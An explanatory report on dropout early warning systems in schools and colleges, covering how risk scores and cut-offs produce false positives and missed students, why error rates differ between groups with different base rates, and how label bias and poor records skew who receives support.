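# Errors in Dropout Prediction and Unequal Support for Minority Students

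## What does a dropout prediction system do, and how can it be wrong?

A dropout early warning system is software that estimates each student's risk of not graduating and shows the estimate to staff. Schools and colleges use these systems to decide who gets tutoring, advising, a mentor or a call home, because few can afford to offer such help to everyone. The software bases its estimates on the records of earlier students, and it is wrong about many individuals. Some students it marks as at risk would have graduated anyway, and some it doesn't mark later drop out. If these mistakes affect students of one race, income level or gender more than others, help can be misdirected more often for that group too.

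### From a student's record to a counsellor's list

Ana is a hypothetical eighth-grader. Her school district has records of her attendance, grades, test scores and any suspensions, and probably of her race and whether her family has a low income. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) describes three steps from such records to a decision: measurement, model learning and action.

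Before a system can assess Ana, its developers have to learn which eighth-graders drop out. They take records from cohorts that finished eighth grade at least four years earlier and match each record with the student's later outcome. They also have to decide what counts as a bad outcome. Wisconsin's statewide system, for example, predicted whether a student would either drop out or take more than four years to graduate, according to *Early Warning Systems*, a Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction web page for schools. Under that definition, flagging a student who graduates in five years counts as a correct prediction.

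In the model learning step, a statistical procedure searches the old records for facts that tended to go together with dropping out. The procedure may be a regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds the weights up, or a random forest, which combines the results of many branching sequences of questions. Either one produces a formula that turns Ana's record into a risk score, say 34 percent. The score is based on correlations, so if her absences push it up, getting her to class would not necessarily bring her actual risk down by the same amount. Kizilcec and Lee warn that people often interpret predictions causally in this way.

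A score of 34 percent is not yet a decision. For that the system needs a cut-off, and the rule is simple enough to write in one line:

D = 1 if f(X) > t, and D = 0 otherwise.

Here X is the student's record, f(X) is the risk score, t is the cut-off and D is the "at risk" flag. The system flags Ana at a cut-off of 30 percent but not at 40 percent, though nothing about her has changed. Where t should be depends on how many students the staff can help and how bad they think it is to miss one who will drop out, so the data alone cannot determine it.

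A dropout prediction system gives staff a list of students it flags as at risk. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a college adviser, a composite based partly on earlier fieldwork, who opens a dashboard at the start of the autumn term and finds forty flagged students. The adviser will need a month to meet them, draft support plans and arrange tutoring or financial aid counselling. One of the forty is managing well and was flagged largely because of their postcode, their funding source and being the first in their family to attend college. An international student who is struggling with coursework in a third language has a score that indicates low risk, because international students in past cohorts mostly finished. This student isn't flagged, so the adviser learns of the problem only when the student fails to register for the next term.

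High schools follow a similar routine. The U.S. Department of Education surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,142 public high schools about the 2014–15 school year. Among those with an early warning system, about a third gave the main responsibility for it to administrators and another third to counsellors. These schools most commonly checked the data weekly. When a student was flagged, 85 percent of them held a meeting of teachers and administrators, 83 percent met the parents and 82 percent drew up a plan for the student. Only 37 percent assigned a mentor and 30 percent a case manager.

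### Origins, and two kinds of system

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) traces these systems to public alarm in the United States in the early 2000s over the number of young people without a high school degree. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made schools and states collect far more data on students. In 2007, Elaine Allensworth and John Easton published a study of Chicago's schools, and Robert Balfanz and colleagues published one of Philadelphia's. Both studies showed that likely dropouts in low-income, mostly Black and Hispanic schools could be identified from a few ordinary facts about their attendance, behaviour and coursework, which educators came to call the "ABC" indicators.

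A school can use the ABCs without machine learning. It can draw up a checklist and flag any student who, for instance, misses a tenth of school days, fails a core course or gets suspended. Many of the systems in the federal survey seem to have worked roughly like this. Nearly all the schools (97 percent) used more than one indicator to trigger help, and they used six on average. Course grades and attendance were the most common. The survey did not cover the cutoffs each school used.

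A machine-learned system replaces the checklist's separate cutoffs with a single score. Wisconsin's used more than 40 inputs, including race, gender, family income, test scores and school size. Such a model can weight some facts more heavily than others, and it can rank students, which a plain checklist does only crudely. But a counsellor may not be able to tell why the model flagged Ana, whereas a checklist shows which cutoff she crossed. Both kinds of system can flag students who would graduate and miss students who would drop out.

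### How common the systems are

The Department of Education found that 52 percent of US public high schools had an early warning system by 2014–15. Large schools were more likely to have one than small schools (58 percent versus 48 percent), but there was no detectable difference by school poverty level or graduation rate. The department counted checklists as well as statistical models, so the 52 percent does not measure how many schools used machine learning.

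The newest national figure is from June 2025, when 62 percent of public schools reported using a "universal screening tool" to identify students at risk, according to Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025), a summary of a survey by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). The questionnaire drafted by NCES (2025) lists early warning systems as one name for such a tool, but it does not limit the risk to dropping out, and the panel includes elementary schools. The ten-point increase from 2014–15 therefore does not measure growth in the use of early warning systems.

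Much of the recent interest is in attendance. Sparks (2024) reported in *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost* that a large majority of districts have adopted early warning systems, with a recent focus on chronic absence. Use still varies by state. In a 2025 survey of principals by Singer, Lenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *What are schools doing to improve attendance?*, 64 percent in Georgia said their schools used an early warning system for attendance, compared with 32 percent in Michigan. Only 17 percent of Georgia's principals responded, so its figure is less reliable than Michigan's. Wisconsin took its early warning dashboards offline in October 2023.

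The available count for colleges is older. APM Reports (2019) estimated that 1,400 were turning to predictive analytics. Colleges rarely build the software themselves. They buy finished platforms such as EAB's Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, or use tools that choose and tune a model automatically. McConvey and colleagues stress that the college therefore receives scores, but its contract generally bars it from inspecting or changing the model that produced them. *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* (Bay, 2026) reports that Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out a new AI platform to about 46,000 students in autumn 2026 to shorten the time between spotting a problem and offering help.

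### The four outcomes of a flag

Any dropout prediction, from a checklist or a model, can turn out in four ways. Kizilcec and Lee illustrate one of their definitions of fairness with a model that flags 60 percent of the students who later drop out and 20 percent of those who do not. In an invented school of 1,000 students, 200 of whom would drop out without extra help, those rates give the following counts.

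| | Would drop out | Would graduate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 true positives | 160 false positives (false alarms) | 280 |
| Not flagged | 80 false negatives (missed students) | 640 true negatives | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Most measures that researchers use to judge these systems are fractions calculated from this table, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

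- The base rate is the share of a group that drops out. Here it is 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of eventual graduates whom the system flagged: 160 of 800, or 20 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of eventual dropouts whom the system did not flag: 80 of 200, or 40 percent. Some papers give the complement, the true positive rate, which is 60 percent.
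- Precision is the share of flagged students who do drop out: 120 of 280, or about 43 percent.

Calibration concerns the scores rather than the flags. A model is well calibrated if, of 100 students with a risk score of 30 percent, about 30 drop out. One student's outcome can't show that a score of 30 percent was wrong, since seven in ten such students should graduate. A well-calibrated model also may not be useful. If 200 of 1,000 students drop out, a model that gives every student a score of 20 percent is perfectly calibrated for the school as a whole but doesn't help a counsellor decide whom to call.

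Overall accuracy, the share of all students the system classified correctly, is an even poorer guide. The system in the table is 76 percent accurate, but one that never flagged anyone would be 80 percent accurate and miss every dropout.

Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the school lowers it, and the system now flags 160 of the 200 future dropouts but also 320 of the 800 future graduates. The false negative rate halves from 40 to 20 percent, while the false positive rate doubles to 40 percent and precision falls to 33 percent. The list grows from 280 students to 480, so if the school can help only 100, someone still has to choose which ones.

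False positives are also hard to identify, because a false positive is a flagged student who would have graduated *without* extra help. Suppose the system flags Ana, a counsellor helps her, and she graduates. Nobody can observe whether she would have graduated without that help. An audit that only compares flags with diplomas will count her as a false positive, even if she would have dropped out without it. Testing a model on cohorts from before staff began acting on its scores avoids this problem, but it means using older data.

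### Terms that change meaning from paper to paper

"False alarm rate" can mean two things. One is the false positive rate, the share of graduates whom the system flagged, which is 20 percent in the table. The other is the false discovery rate, the share of flagged students who graduated, which is 160 of 280, or 57 percent. The false discovery rate equals 100 percent minus precision. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 20 percent even though most of the students on a counsellor's list were going to graduate anyway.

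The word "positive" can also cause confusion. In medicine, a positive test indicates disease, and many papers on dropout similarly count "at risk" as the positive result. Others count predicted success as positive, which swaps the two errors. McConvey and colleagues use this second convention, so their false positive is a struggling student left off an adviser's list, and their false negative is a successful student who takes up an advising slot. A high false positive rate in their paper therefore means many missed students, while under the first convention it would mean many needless flags. In this report, "positive" always means flagged as at risk, whichever convention a source follows.

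### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

These measures can be calculated separately for each group of students, and the results often differ. American discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Kizilcec and Lee illustrate the difference with college admissions. An admissions office that directly weighs applicants' race engages in disparate treatment. If the office ignores race but still admits disproportionately few applicants from one racial group, the result is a disparate impact.

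A dropout prediction system can have a disparate impact even if nobody treats Black students differently on purpose. Suppose a district uses one cut-off for everybody, and the system misses 30 percent of the white students who later drop out but 50 percent of the Black students who do. Black students who need help are then less likely to be offered it than white students who need it. Kizilcec and Lee think most unfair algorithms are unintentionally unfair in this way. They note that equalising error rates typically takes separate cut-offs for separate groups, which here would mean a lower one for Black students. But setting a student's cut-off by race treats students differently because of race, so it may count as disparate treatment.

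## How does a wrong prediction change who gets help?

A risk score affects a student only through what the school does with it. The system ranks students and flags those above the cut-off, and staff contact the flagged students. Some accept the help, and it works for some of those who do. A group can lose out at any of these steps. An audit of the model's errors covers only the ranking and flagging, so two groups with equal error rates may still get unequal help.

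### From a risk score to actual support

When students are ranked for help by predicted risk, a group is disadvantaged if the model underestimates its students' risk. Suppose a third of students with records like Ana's drop out, but the model gives them a score of 24 percent. Ana then ranks below classmates with an accurate score of 30 percent, although she is more likely to drop out than they are.

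The cut-off can hurt a group even when every score is accurate. Suppose 100 students each have a 25 percent risk of dropping out, and their school flags only students above 30 percent. The school flags none of them, and about 25 drop out. It could lower the cut-off, but only if its staff can handle a longer list. McConvey and colleagues used cut-offs that flagged roughly 8 to 25 percent of students, depending on the group, a range they considered typical of what college advisers can manage. In the arrangement they describe, students not on the list get no proactive contact.

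Once staff have the list, they use their own judgment. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied the logs of five advisers at Georgia State University who held 5,269 meetings with students during a randomised trial of intensive advising. One adviser chose nearby classrooms for a student whose medical condition made long walks impossible, a need that no administrative record would have suggested. To find out how common such cases were, the researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results after accounting for the data an algorithm could have used. They estimate that two in three actions plausibly drew on information an algorithm lacked.

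The test can't prove this, because other causes could produce the same statistical pattern. The researchers also had no access to the risk scores from the time, so they could not check whether advisers corrected the model's mistakes, or for which groups. Discretion can also make bias worse. Schechtman and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people followed risk scores selectively, often in ways that amplified existing biases. An adviser can learn about a medical condition only from a student they meet.

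Students then have to take up the help. In spring 2021, Aspire Public Schools, a network of charter schools in California, offered its 7,000 middle and high school students free online tutoring at any hour. *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2025) reports that only 19 percent ever used it at baseline, and that low-performing students were even less likely to log in. In a randomised trial with 4,763 students, messages to students alone made no difference. Messages to both students and their parents raised use by 46 percent, or almost nine percentage points, but most students still did not use the tutoring. If a school responds to a flag by emailing a link to a tutoring site, many correctly flagged students will probably get no help.

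The students at highest risk are not always those who benefit most from help. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent. The researchers then compared ways of choosing students if the colleges could contact only half. Choosing those least likely to apply, as an early warning system would, performed very poorly. The best policy put students with a middling chance of applying first and those with a low chance last, and it achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of contacting everyone.

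One of their models shows why this can happen. It assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, c, to every student's log-odds of applying:

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + c

Here p₀ is the student's chance of applying without the reminder, and p₁ is the chance with it. If c is 0.5, the reminder raises a 50 percent chance to 62 percent, but a 10 percent chance to only about 15 percent. A text message is very light help, and a year of tutoring might well benefit the students at highest risk most. But if a school offers only light help and most of one group's students are at very high risk, that group may gain little even when the flags are accurate.

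### What happens when there are too few places

Schools and ministries can often help only a small fraction of the students who need it. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, describe a project with El Salvador's Ministry of Education to identify students who would not return to school the following year. The analysis selected the 10,000 students at highest risk from annual cohorts of about 300,000. About a quarter of students in the data, or roughly 75,000 a year, did not return, so even a perfect model would have left out about 65,000 of them.

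When a support program has a fixed number of places, errors in one group affect students in other groups. A student who is flagged as at risk but would have graduated anyway takes a place that could have gone to a future dropout, who may well belong to another group. If there were a place for every student who might need one, a false positive would waste money but leave nobody out.

Places can also go to students the system never flagged. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, model a service that encourages high-risk people to ask for help and then serves whoever asks. In their example, 10 percent of 100 people would ask unprompted, and 60 percent would ask if flagged. Flagging the 40 people at highest risk produces 30 requests on average, 24 from flagged people and 6 from the rest. If the service has ten places and assigns them at random among those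 who ask, about eight go to flagged people and two to lower-risk people who were not flagged. Chan and colleagues call this cannibalisation, and in this example the service would do better to flag only the top 30. In the same way, if students from richer families are more likely to ask for tutoring unprompted, they could take some of the places that a school meant for poorer students it had flagged.

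### A worked example with 150 places

A hypothetical school has 1,000 students in two groups. Without extra help, 80 of the 800 students in Group A and 60 of the 200 in Group B will drop out. The school can help 150 students, and it helps everyone it flags.

The school can choose between two models. Model 1's scores are equally well calibrated for both groups. Model 2 ranks students within each group in the same order as Model 1, but it understates the risk of everyone in group B, perhaps because the school's records contain less information about them. Group B's students therefore rank lower in the combined list, and 30 of the 150 places move from group B to group A.

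| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 75 | 75 | 105 | 45 |
| Future dropouts flagged | 35 | 40 | 42 | 27 |
| Future graduates flagged | 40 | 35 | 63 | 18 |
| Future dropouts missed | 45 | 20 | 38 | 33 |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 25.0% | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| False negative rate | 56.3% | 33.3% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Precision | 46.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

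Under Model 1, group B's future graduates are more likely to be flagged than group A's, by 19.4 percentage points. Model 2 narrows this gap to 4.1 points by flagging fewer students in group B, including fewer of those who need help. It misses 33 of B's future dropouts, compared with 20 under Model 1. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would overlook these missed students and prefer Model 2.

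Thirty places moved from group B to group A. Of the 30 students in group B who lost a place, 13 (43 percent) will drop out. Only 7 (23 percent) of the 30 who gained one in group A will, and the other 23 are false positives. With its 150 places, the school now reaches 69 future dropouts, compared with 75 under Model 1.

The same change raises precision from 53 to 60 percent in group B and lowers it from 47 to 40 percent in group A. Model 2 in effect sets a higher bar for B, whose students now have to be at greater risk to be flagged. B's flags are more often correct only because the model doesn't flag some students whom it would have flagged in group A, so the higher precision doesn't show that Model 2 works especially well for B.

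Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) found something similar in real data from Virginia. In *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, they built a model to predict whether community college students would complete a course with a grade of C or better. Among students who did not, the model correctly identified a larger share of Black students than of white students, and its "at risk" predictions were also more often correct for Black students. But at nearly every level of predicted risk, Black students did worse than white students, so the model underestimated Black students' risk. Other researchers had taken similar error rates as evidence that such models overestimate it.

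If a college had used this model to help the 10 percent of students with the lowest scores, some Black students would have lost places to white students at lower risk. Bird and colleagues estimated this effect by swapping students in and out of the selected group until both races had the same actual success rate. The corrected group contained 23 percent more Black students and 14 percent fewer white students. This correction requires knowing every student's actual outcome, so a college could use it to audit a model but not to choose whom to help this term.

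### Who is harmed depends on what a flag brings

In the cases so far, flagged students got help, so mistakes harmed those who should have been flagged but weren't. If a flag leads to something bad instead, the harm falls on students who are flagged wrongly. The American Educational Research Association's press release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* makes this point about models that wrongly predict failure for Black and Hispanic students. A college that used such a model to select applicants could deny these students admission, while one that used it to assign tutors could give them more support.

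In *Case Study* (2020), Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues set out a rule for choosing fairness measures based on which errors harm people. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for 150 people likely to face another misdemeanour case. A plan would take effect only if the person returned, so someone flagged wrongly lost nothing, while someone missed could lose the chance of help. The researchers compared the share of people in need that the list would reach in each racial group. For decisions that punish, such as denying bail, they would look at false positives instead. They acknowledge that their choice assumes the plans help people, and say the office should keep testing this.

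A dropout flag may both help and harm a student. Kizilcec and Lee warn that instructors may expect less of a flagged student and treat the student in ways that reduce their performance, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect. So the label may harm a student who was flagged by mistake, while a student who should have been flagged but wasn't may suffer from the lack of support.

Two invented composite students in McConvey and colleagues' scenario illustrate these harms. One is managing well but is flagged, and she sees the flag as the college's judgment that she does not belong. If the flag led only to an offer of tutoring she could decline, it would do her little harm, though it would still take some of the adviser's time. The other, an international student whom the system missed, is harmed because nobody contacts him, but only if the adviser had something useful to offer.

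McConvey and colleagues built a replica of the college's system and tested it on 42,138 students. After they calibrated its scores, the replica wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the domestic students who finished on time, compared with 2 percent of the international students who did. It missed 56 percent of the international students who did not finish on time, compared with 44 percent of the domestic ones.

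How much a missed student loses also depends on what happens after flagging. In the worked example, Model 1 flags 40 of group B's future dropouts and Model 2 flags 27. Suppose staff reach 80 percent of the flagged students, half of those accept help, and the help leads one in four of those who accept to graduate instead of dropping out. Then about four students in group B graduate because of Model 1's flags, compared with about three for Model 2. The difference would be larger if the support worked better, and zero if it had no effect. Trials of such support have had uneven results, so a school can't assume that flagging more students in a group always benefits that group.

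### Which measure answers which complaint

Students who feel that a system has treated their group unfairly may have different complaints. The table matches three complaints with the measures that can test them and shows which group in the worked example has the stronger case.

| Complaint | Measure to compare | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We were overlooked" | False negative rate | A (56% against 33%) | B (55% against 48%) |
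| "We were labelled" | False positive rate | B (25% against 6%) | B (13% against 9%) |
| "Others at equal risk came first" | Dropout rates of students with the same risk score | Neither | B |

When very few places are available, comparing false negative rates can hide a large gap between groups in future dropouts' chances of getting help. Suppose a system flags 10 percent of one group's future dropouts and 4 percent of another's. The false negative rates, 90 and 96 percent, look similar, but a future dropout in the first group is two and a half times as likely to get help. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore use the ratio between groups' recall, or true positive rate, which is the share of future dropouts the system flags. In the El Salvador data, they found differences in recall of as much as 250 percent between students who were unusually old for their grade and everyone else.

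Precision is only limited evidence for the third complaint, which is about students just above and just below the cut-off, because it averages over everyone on the list, including students far above the cut-off. Two groups can have different precision under a single fair cut-off if one has more students at very high risk. They can also have equal precision under a very unfair system. Kizilcec and Lee imagine a course that 25 percent of men and 50 percent of women will drop. A system could flag every man but only a handful of women, and a quarter of those flagged women might drop out. Precision would then be 25 percent for both groups, but nearly all the women who needed help would get none. Comparing students with the same score, as Bird and colleagues did, is a better test.

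A school may not be able to satisfy all three complaints at once. In the worked example, no student under Model 1 can complain that others at equal risk came first, but the school overlooks a larger share of group A's dropouts than of group B's. It could equalize these shares by moving places from B to A. If the 30 places that Model 2 moves are all about equally useful, moving 23 would be enough, and the school would then flag about half of the future dropouts in each group. But the students who lost places would on average be at greater risk than those who gained them, and the school would flag about five fewer future dropouts overall.

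More places would reduce this conflict. In Los Angeles, Rodolfa and colleagues calculated that if the City Attorney's Office prepared 218 plans, it could keep all 150 people on its original list and raise every racial group's recall to roughly that of the best-served group. With 150 plans, it could equalise recall only by leaving out some of the people at highest risk. The researchers presented both options to the office and regarded the choice as a matter of policy.

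## Why are the errors unequal between groups?

If one group drops out more often than another, an imperfect system can't have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups, even when its scores are accurate. Unequal errors also come from problems in school records, which can misclassify students' outcomes, contain more about some students than about others, or obscure the effect of earlier help. These problems make the scores themselves wrong.

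### The arithmetic of unequal base rates

Take a group of N students with base rate p, so that Np of them will drop out. The system flags a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate, which gives Np × (1 − FNR) true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. At a precision of 40 percent, for example, there are 1.5. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) students who will graduate gives the false positive rate, FPR:

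FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out this identity in a study of software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The identity also holds for the invented school of 1,000 students. Under Model 1, group B has a base rate of 30 percent, a precision of 53.3 percent and a false negative rate of 33.3 percent, so its false positive rate is 0.429 × 0.875 × 0.667, or 25 percent. The same calculation gives 5.6 percent for group A, which has a base rate of 10 percent.

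Suppose the school finds a model with a precision of 50 percent and a false negative rate of 50 percent in both groups. In group A, it flags 40 of the 80 future dropouts and 40 of the 720 future graduates, a false positive rate of 5.6 percent. In group B, it flags 30 of the 60 future dropouts and 30 of the 140 future graduates, a false positive rate of 21.4 percent. To bring B's false positive rate down to A's, the school would have to either let precision differ between the groups or keep it at 50 percent and miss 87 percent of B's future dropouts.

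Chouldechova's data came from Broward County, Florida, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. The news organisation ProPublica had called the county's risk scores biased because the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The vendor replied that precision was about the same for both races. The identity shows that equal precision made some gap in the error rates unavoidable with those base rates.

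The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates is small when groups drop out at similar rates. *Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) studied 667 computer engineering students at a European university. Among them, 41 percent of women and 43 percent of men dropped out, so a model could have nearly equal precision and error rates for both. But 58 percent of foreign students dropped out, compared with 41 percent of nationals. A model with equal precision and equal false negative rates for these two groups would wrongly flag foreign students who stayed about twice as often as nationals who stayed.

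In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, future dropouts have the same average score in both groups, and future graduates have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

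A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of a group's future dropouts and y that of its future graduates. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranged, this is:

y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x is 40 percent in both groups of the invented school, y has to be about 7 percent in group A and 26 percent in group B. Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with x at 100 percent and y at zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their proof applies to any method of producing the scores, including a counsellor estimating each student's risk from memory.

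### What an error-rate gap can prove

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a poor test of whether an algorithm is fair, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group. For example, suppose a school flags every student whose dropout risk is above 30 percent, and two groups of 200 students each have a dropout rate of 20 percent. In one group, 100 students have a 5 percent risk and 100 have a 35 percent risk. The school flags the 100 at higher risk, who include 35 of the group's 40 future dropouts and 65 of its 160 future graduates. In the other group, all 200 students have a 20 percent risk, so the school flags nobody and misses all 40 future dropouts.

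One group has a false positive rate of 41 percent and a false negative rate of 12.5 percent, while the other has rates of zero and 100 percent. The rates differ even though the base rates are equal, the scores are calibrated, and the school used one cut-off for everybody.

A model can have a high false positive rate for a group without having poor information about it. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data. It separated reoffenders from others slightly better among Black defendants than among white ones, but its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then made Black defendants' scores less informative by giving high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. A college could likewise lower a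 group's false positive rate by ignoring useful information about the students in that group.

According to Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, gaps in outcomes between racial groups, combined with different spreads of performance within them, can lead to biased predictions. Critics can also argue that schooling and policy produce the differences in base rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped produce the differences in reoffending, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately identifying a real pattern.

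Some evidence suggests that colleges can change their dropout rates. The European university reorganised its first-year courses so that students studied programming in their first term. Dropout fell from 46 percent under the old plan to 35 percent under the new one, which Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues attribute to the change. They compared different cohorts without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) estimates that slow progress in the first two terms raises dropout by about 25 percentage points. It attributes the problem to a mismatch between the pace of the curriculum and the preparation of 66 percent of entering students, and recommends changing the curriculum as well as helping individual students.

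Unfair treatment may be why a student is at risk, but that alone doesn't mean a school should lower the student's score. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine a girl who is likely to fail because her parents or earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Scoring her as if she were a boy could mean she doesn't get a tutor. If flagged students get help, she is better off with a score that reflects her actual risk, even if the cause of that risk is unfair.

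The objection is weaker when the spread of the scores comes from poor records. In the example of 200 students with identical scores, half may have a 5 percent risk and half a 35 percent risk, but a school that has only their postcodes may be unable to tell the two halves apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with redlining, in which banks judged applicants by neighbourhood and so turned away creditworthy people from minority groups. Such scores can be perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who finds an error-rate gap has to check both whether students with the same score have the same outcomes and how much the school knows about each group.

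### Outcomes that count the wrong thing

Even those checks rely on the recorded outcome being the one the school cares about. If the model instead predicts a stand-in that is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for some groups, researchers call the problem label bias.

Late graduation is an example. Suppose 10 of 100 students in each of two groups leave school without a diploma, and another 2 in the first group and 10 in the second take five years to graduate. If the system counts everyone who hasn't graduated after four years as a failure, as Wisconsin's did, it records failure rates of 12 and 20 percent. A model that predicted this outcome perfectly would flag 20 students in the second group, 10 of whom would graduate a year late.

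Some fifth-year students may well want help, so whether these flags are mistakes depends on the program's purpose. The problem arises when a school defines failure one way but treats the flags as predictions of something else.

Transfers cause a similar problem. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues counted students as dropouts if they enrolled in the first year but did not appear in the second. As worded, this definition includes students who moved to another university and finished there. If foreign students transfer more often, some of their higher dropout rate comes from transfers, and a model trained on these records will overestimate their risk of leaving education altogether.

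A student with good grades who leaves because they run out of money gets the same "dropout" label as one who leaves after failing every course. A model trained on both may correctly predict that students from poor families are more likely to leave. But if the college responds by offering tutoring, some of them get help they don't need and still lack money. McConvey and colleagues cite earlier criticism that the likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable measure of needing help.

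Kizilcec and Lee note that graders' bias and unequal access to learning resources can both lower the grades of historically disadvantaged students. A model trained to predict grades will reproduce both effects. Unequal resources may leave a student knowing less, which tutoring could address, but a grader's bias lowers the grade without changing what the student knows.

### Inputs that record what adults did

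A suspension depends on both what a student did and an adult's decision to punish it. Suppose Ana has two suspensions for repeated lateness, and a student at a neighbouring school that suspends students only for fighting also has two. A model that uses only the number of suspensions will raise both students' risk scores by the same amount. If misbehaviour, rather than the suspension itself, predicts dropping out, Ana's score will be too high. If adults suspend Black students for conduct they overlook in white students, the model will overestimate Black students' risk in the same way.

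A suspension can also directly raise a student's risk of dropping out, because the student misses lessons. A higher score is then partly correct, even if the suspension was unfair. Researchers cannot tell from the number of suspensions alone how much of their link with dropping out comes from misbehaviour and how much from the punishment.

Trying to correct the errors by adding information about each school's discipline can make them worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain why with the example of arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Yet they are also more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests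 from neighbourhood as well as past arrests will therefore give them a higher score, although their risk of offending is lower.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule for models in which the extra input has a linear effect. Let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the recorded stand-in, Z the extra input and X the other inputs. Leaving out Z improves predictions of Y if:

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

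In words, among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z goes with more of the recorded outcome but less of the real one, or the reverse. Schools usually can't check this directly because they don't observe the real outcome, Y. The researchers had real records for 25,918 felony arrests, but they couldn't observe who went on to offend either, so they simulated it. When they assumed that neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour, a model without neighbourhood did better on the simulated offences.

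The same problem would affect a district that used future suspensions to measure future misbehaviour. Knowing that Ana attends a strict school would improve its predictions of her suspensions but could worsen its predictions of her behaviour. If the district predicts graduation and records it accurately, the argument for leaving out the school doesn't apply. More information should then generally help, because the model can learn that a suspension at a strict school signals less risk than one elsewhere.

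Other inputs depend on what schools offer. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of grades in Advanced Placement courses, college-level courses taught in high schools. Students in low-income districts are less likely to have access to them. If a model treats a missing Advanced Placement grade as a sign of weak preparation, it penalises students whose schools don't offer the course.

### Incomplete, scarce and outdated records

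Even when outcomes and inputs mean the same thing for everyone, a model can predict one group less well. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap in error between two groups into three parts:

gap = | noise gap + bias gap + variance gap |

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Bias, in the narrow statistical sense used here, is the error that arises because the chosen type of model can't fit the real pattern. Variance is the error that comes from training the model on one particular set of students rather than another.

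Noise is high when a school's records do little to distinguish students who will leave from those who will stay. Bird and colleagues found that the administrative data at Virginia's community colleges were less useful for predicting the success of Black students than of white students, particularly among new students, whose records contained no earlier college grades.

Missing records can also push scores in the wrong direction. *CS-Guide* (2025) describes a system that monitors computer science students and gives them feedback. The system used grades from Canvas, the software where instructors posted them. Canvas filled in unsubmitted assignments with the student's average on submitted ones, even after the deadline. A student who averaged 80 percent on five assignments and skipped five more would still show an 80 percent average, although counting the missing work as zero would give 40.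 The inflated grades delayed help. If students with jobs or children skip more assignments, this practice will hide more of their problems. The developers also found that missing progress reports were a strong sign of distress, so a system that discards incomplete records can miss the students who most need help.

Statistical bias can arise when one formula is used for all students. Absences might be a strong warning sign for most students but a weak one for a small group that often misses school for religious holidays. A single weight for absences will mostly fit the majority and overestimate the small group's risk. A more flexible model, or a separate one for each group, could capture the difference, but only with data on enough students.

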